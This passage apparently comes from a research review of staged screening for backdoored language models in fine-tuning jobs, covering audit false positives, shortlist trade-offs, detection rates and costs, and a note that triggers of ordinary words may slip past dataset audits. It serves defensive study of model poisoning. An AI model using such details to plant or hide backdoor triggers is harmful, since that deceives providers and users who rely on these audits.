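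False alarms can also persist when an audit is repeated. The method flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in all three runs with fresh samples. Fine-tuning had taught this model to use the phrase "make sure" when summarising dialogues. The first stage selects the tasks that fine-tuning has changed most, and harmless new behaviour is likely to appear in those tasks.

Even so, the first stage was well worth having. When the researchers skipped it and tested all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Testing every task also took about 31 times as much GPU time.

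The first stage worked less well when the customer's benign data covered more tasks. In a test on 12 poisoned models, increasing the number of benign training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100 reduced the number of correct reports from 8 to at most 2. Lengthening the first stage's shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to 8 with no false positives, but the second stage had to generate 3.3 times as much text. In the main experiment, however, the longer shortlist led to false positives on three of eight clean models.

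Other work on staged screening is further from a provider's situation. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies participants who train a model together and screen one another's updates. One test checks a single answer to each prompt. Used alone, it detected 90.3% of malicious updates with 0.2% false positives. The other keeps 16 possible continuations of each prompt to recover the attacker's target string. It detected 91.8% with no false positives but took 73% of the screening time. Detection rates varied by more than ten percentage points between runs, so the experiment shows no clear advantage for the slower test. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, also describes a two-stage approach to screening LoRA adapters before deployment.

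Egler and colleagues' super-agent reviews ten separate audits of each job. At the prices they report, using it on 10,000 jobs would cost at least $100,000 by a rough estimate. A provider could instead run one $1 audit on every job, with a threshold loose enough to flag 5% of benign jobs, and send only the flagged jobs to the super-agent. That would cost about $15,000.

The saving would mean fewer detections. A single audit at that threshold detected 40.4% of attacks, so the staged version could catch at most 4 of the 10 malicious jobs, compared with about 5 for the super-agent alone. If the stages' errors were independent, it would catch 2. Egler and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so the true figure is unknown.

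The choice of stages matters as well as their number. A summariser and an agent that read the same dataset could both miss a trigger made of ordinary words. A test of the weights, or of the model's behaviour on varied everyday prompts, would fail for different reasons. If the provider can afford to run such a test alongside the first scan and investigate every job that either one flags, it would be less likely to miss a subtle trigger. This would also send more benign jobs to the agent, so the provider would need to confirm triggers before blocking anyone.
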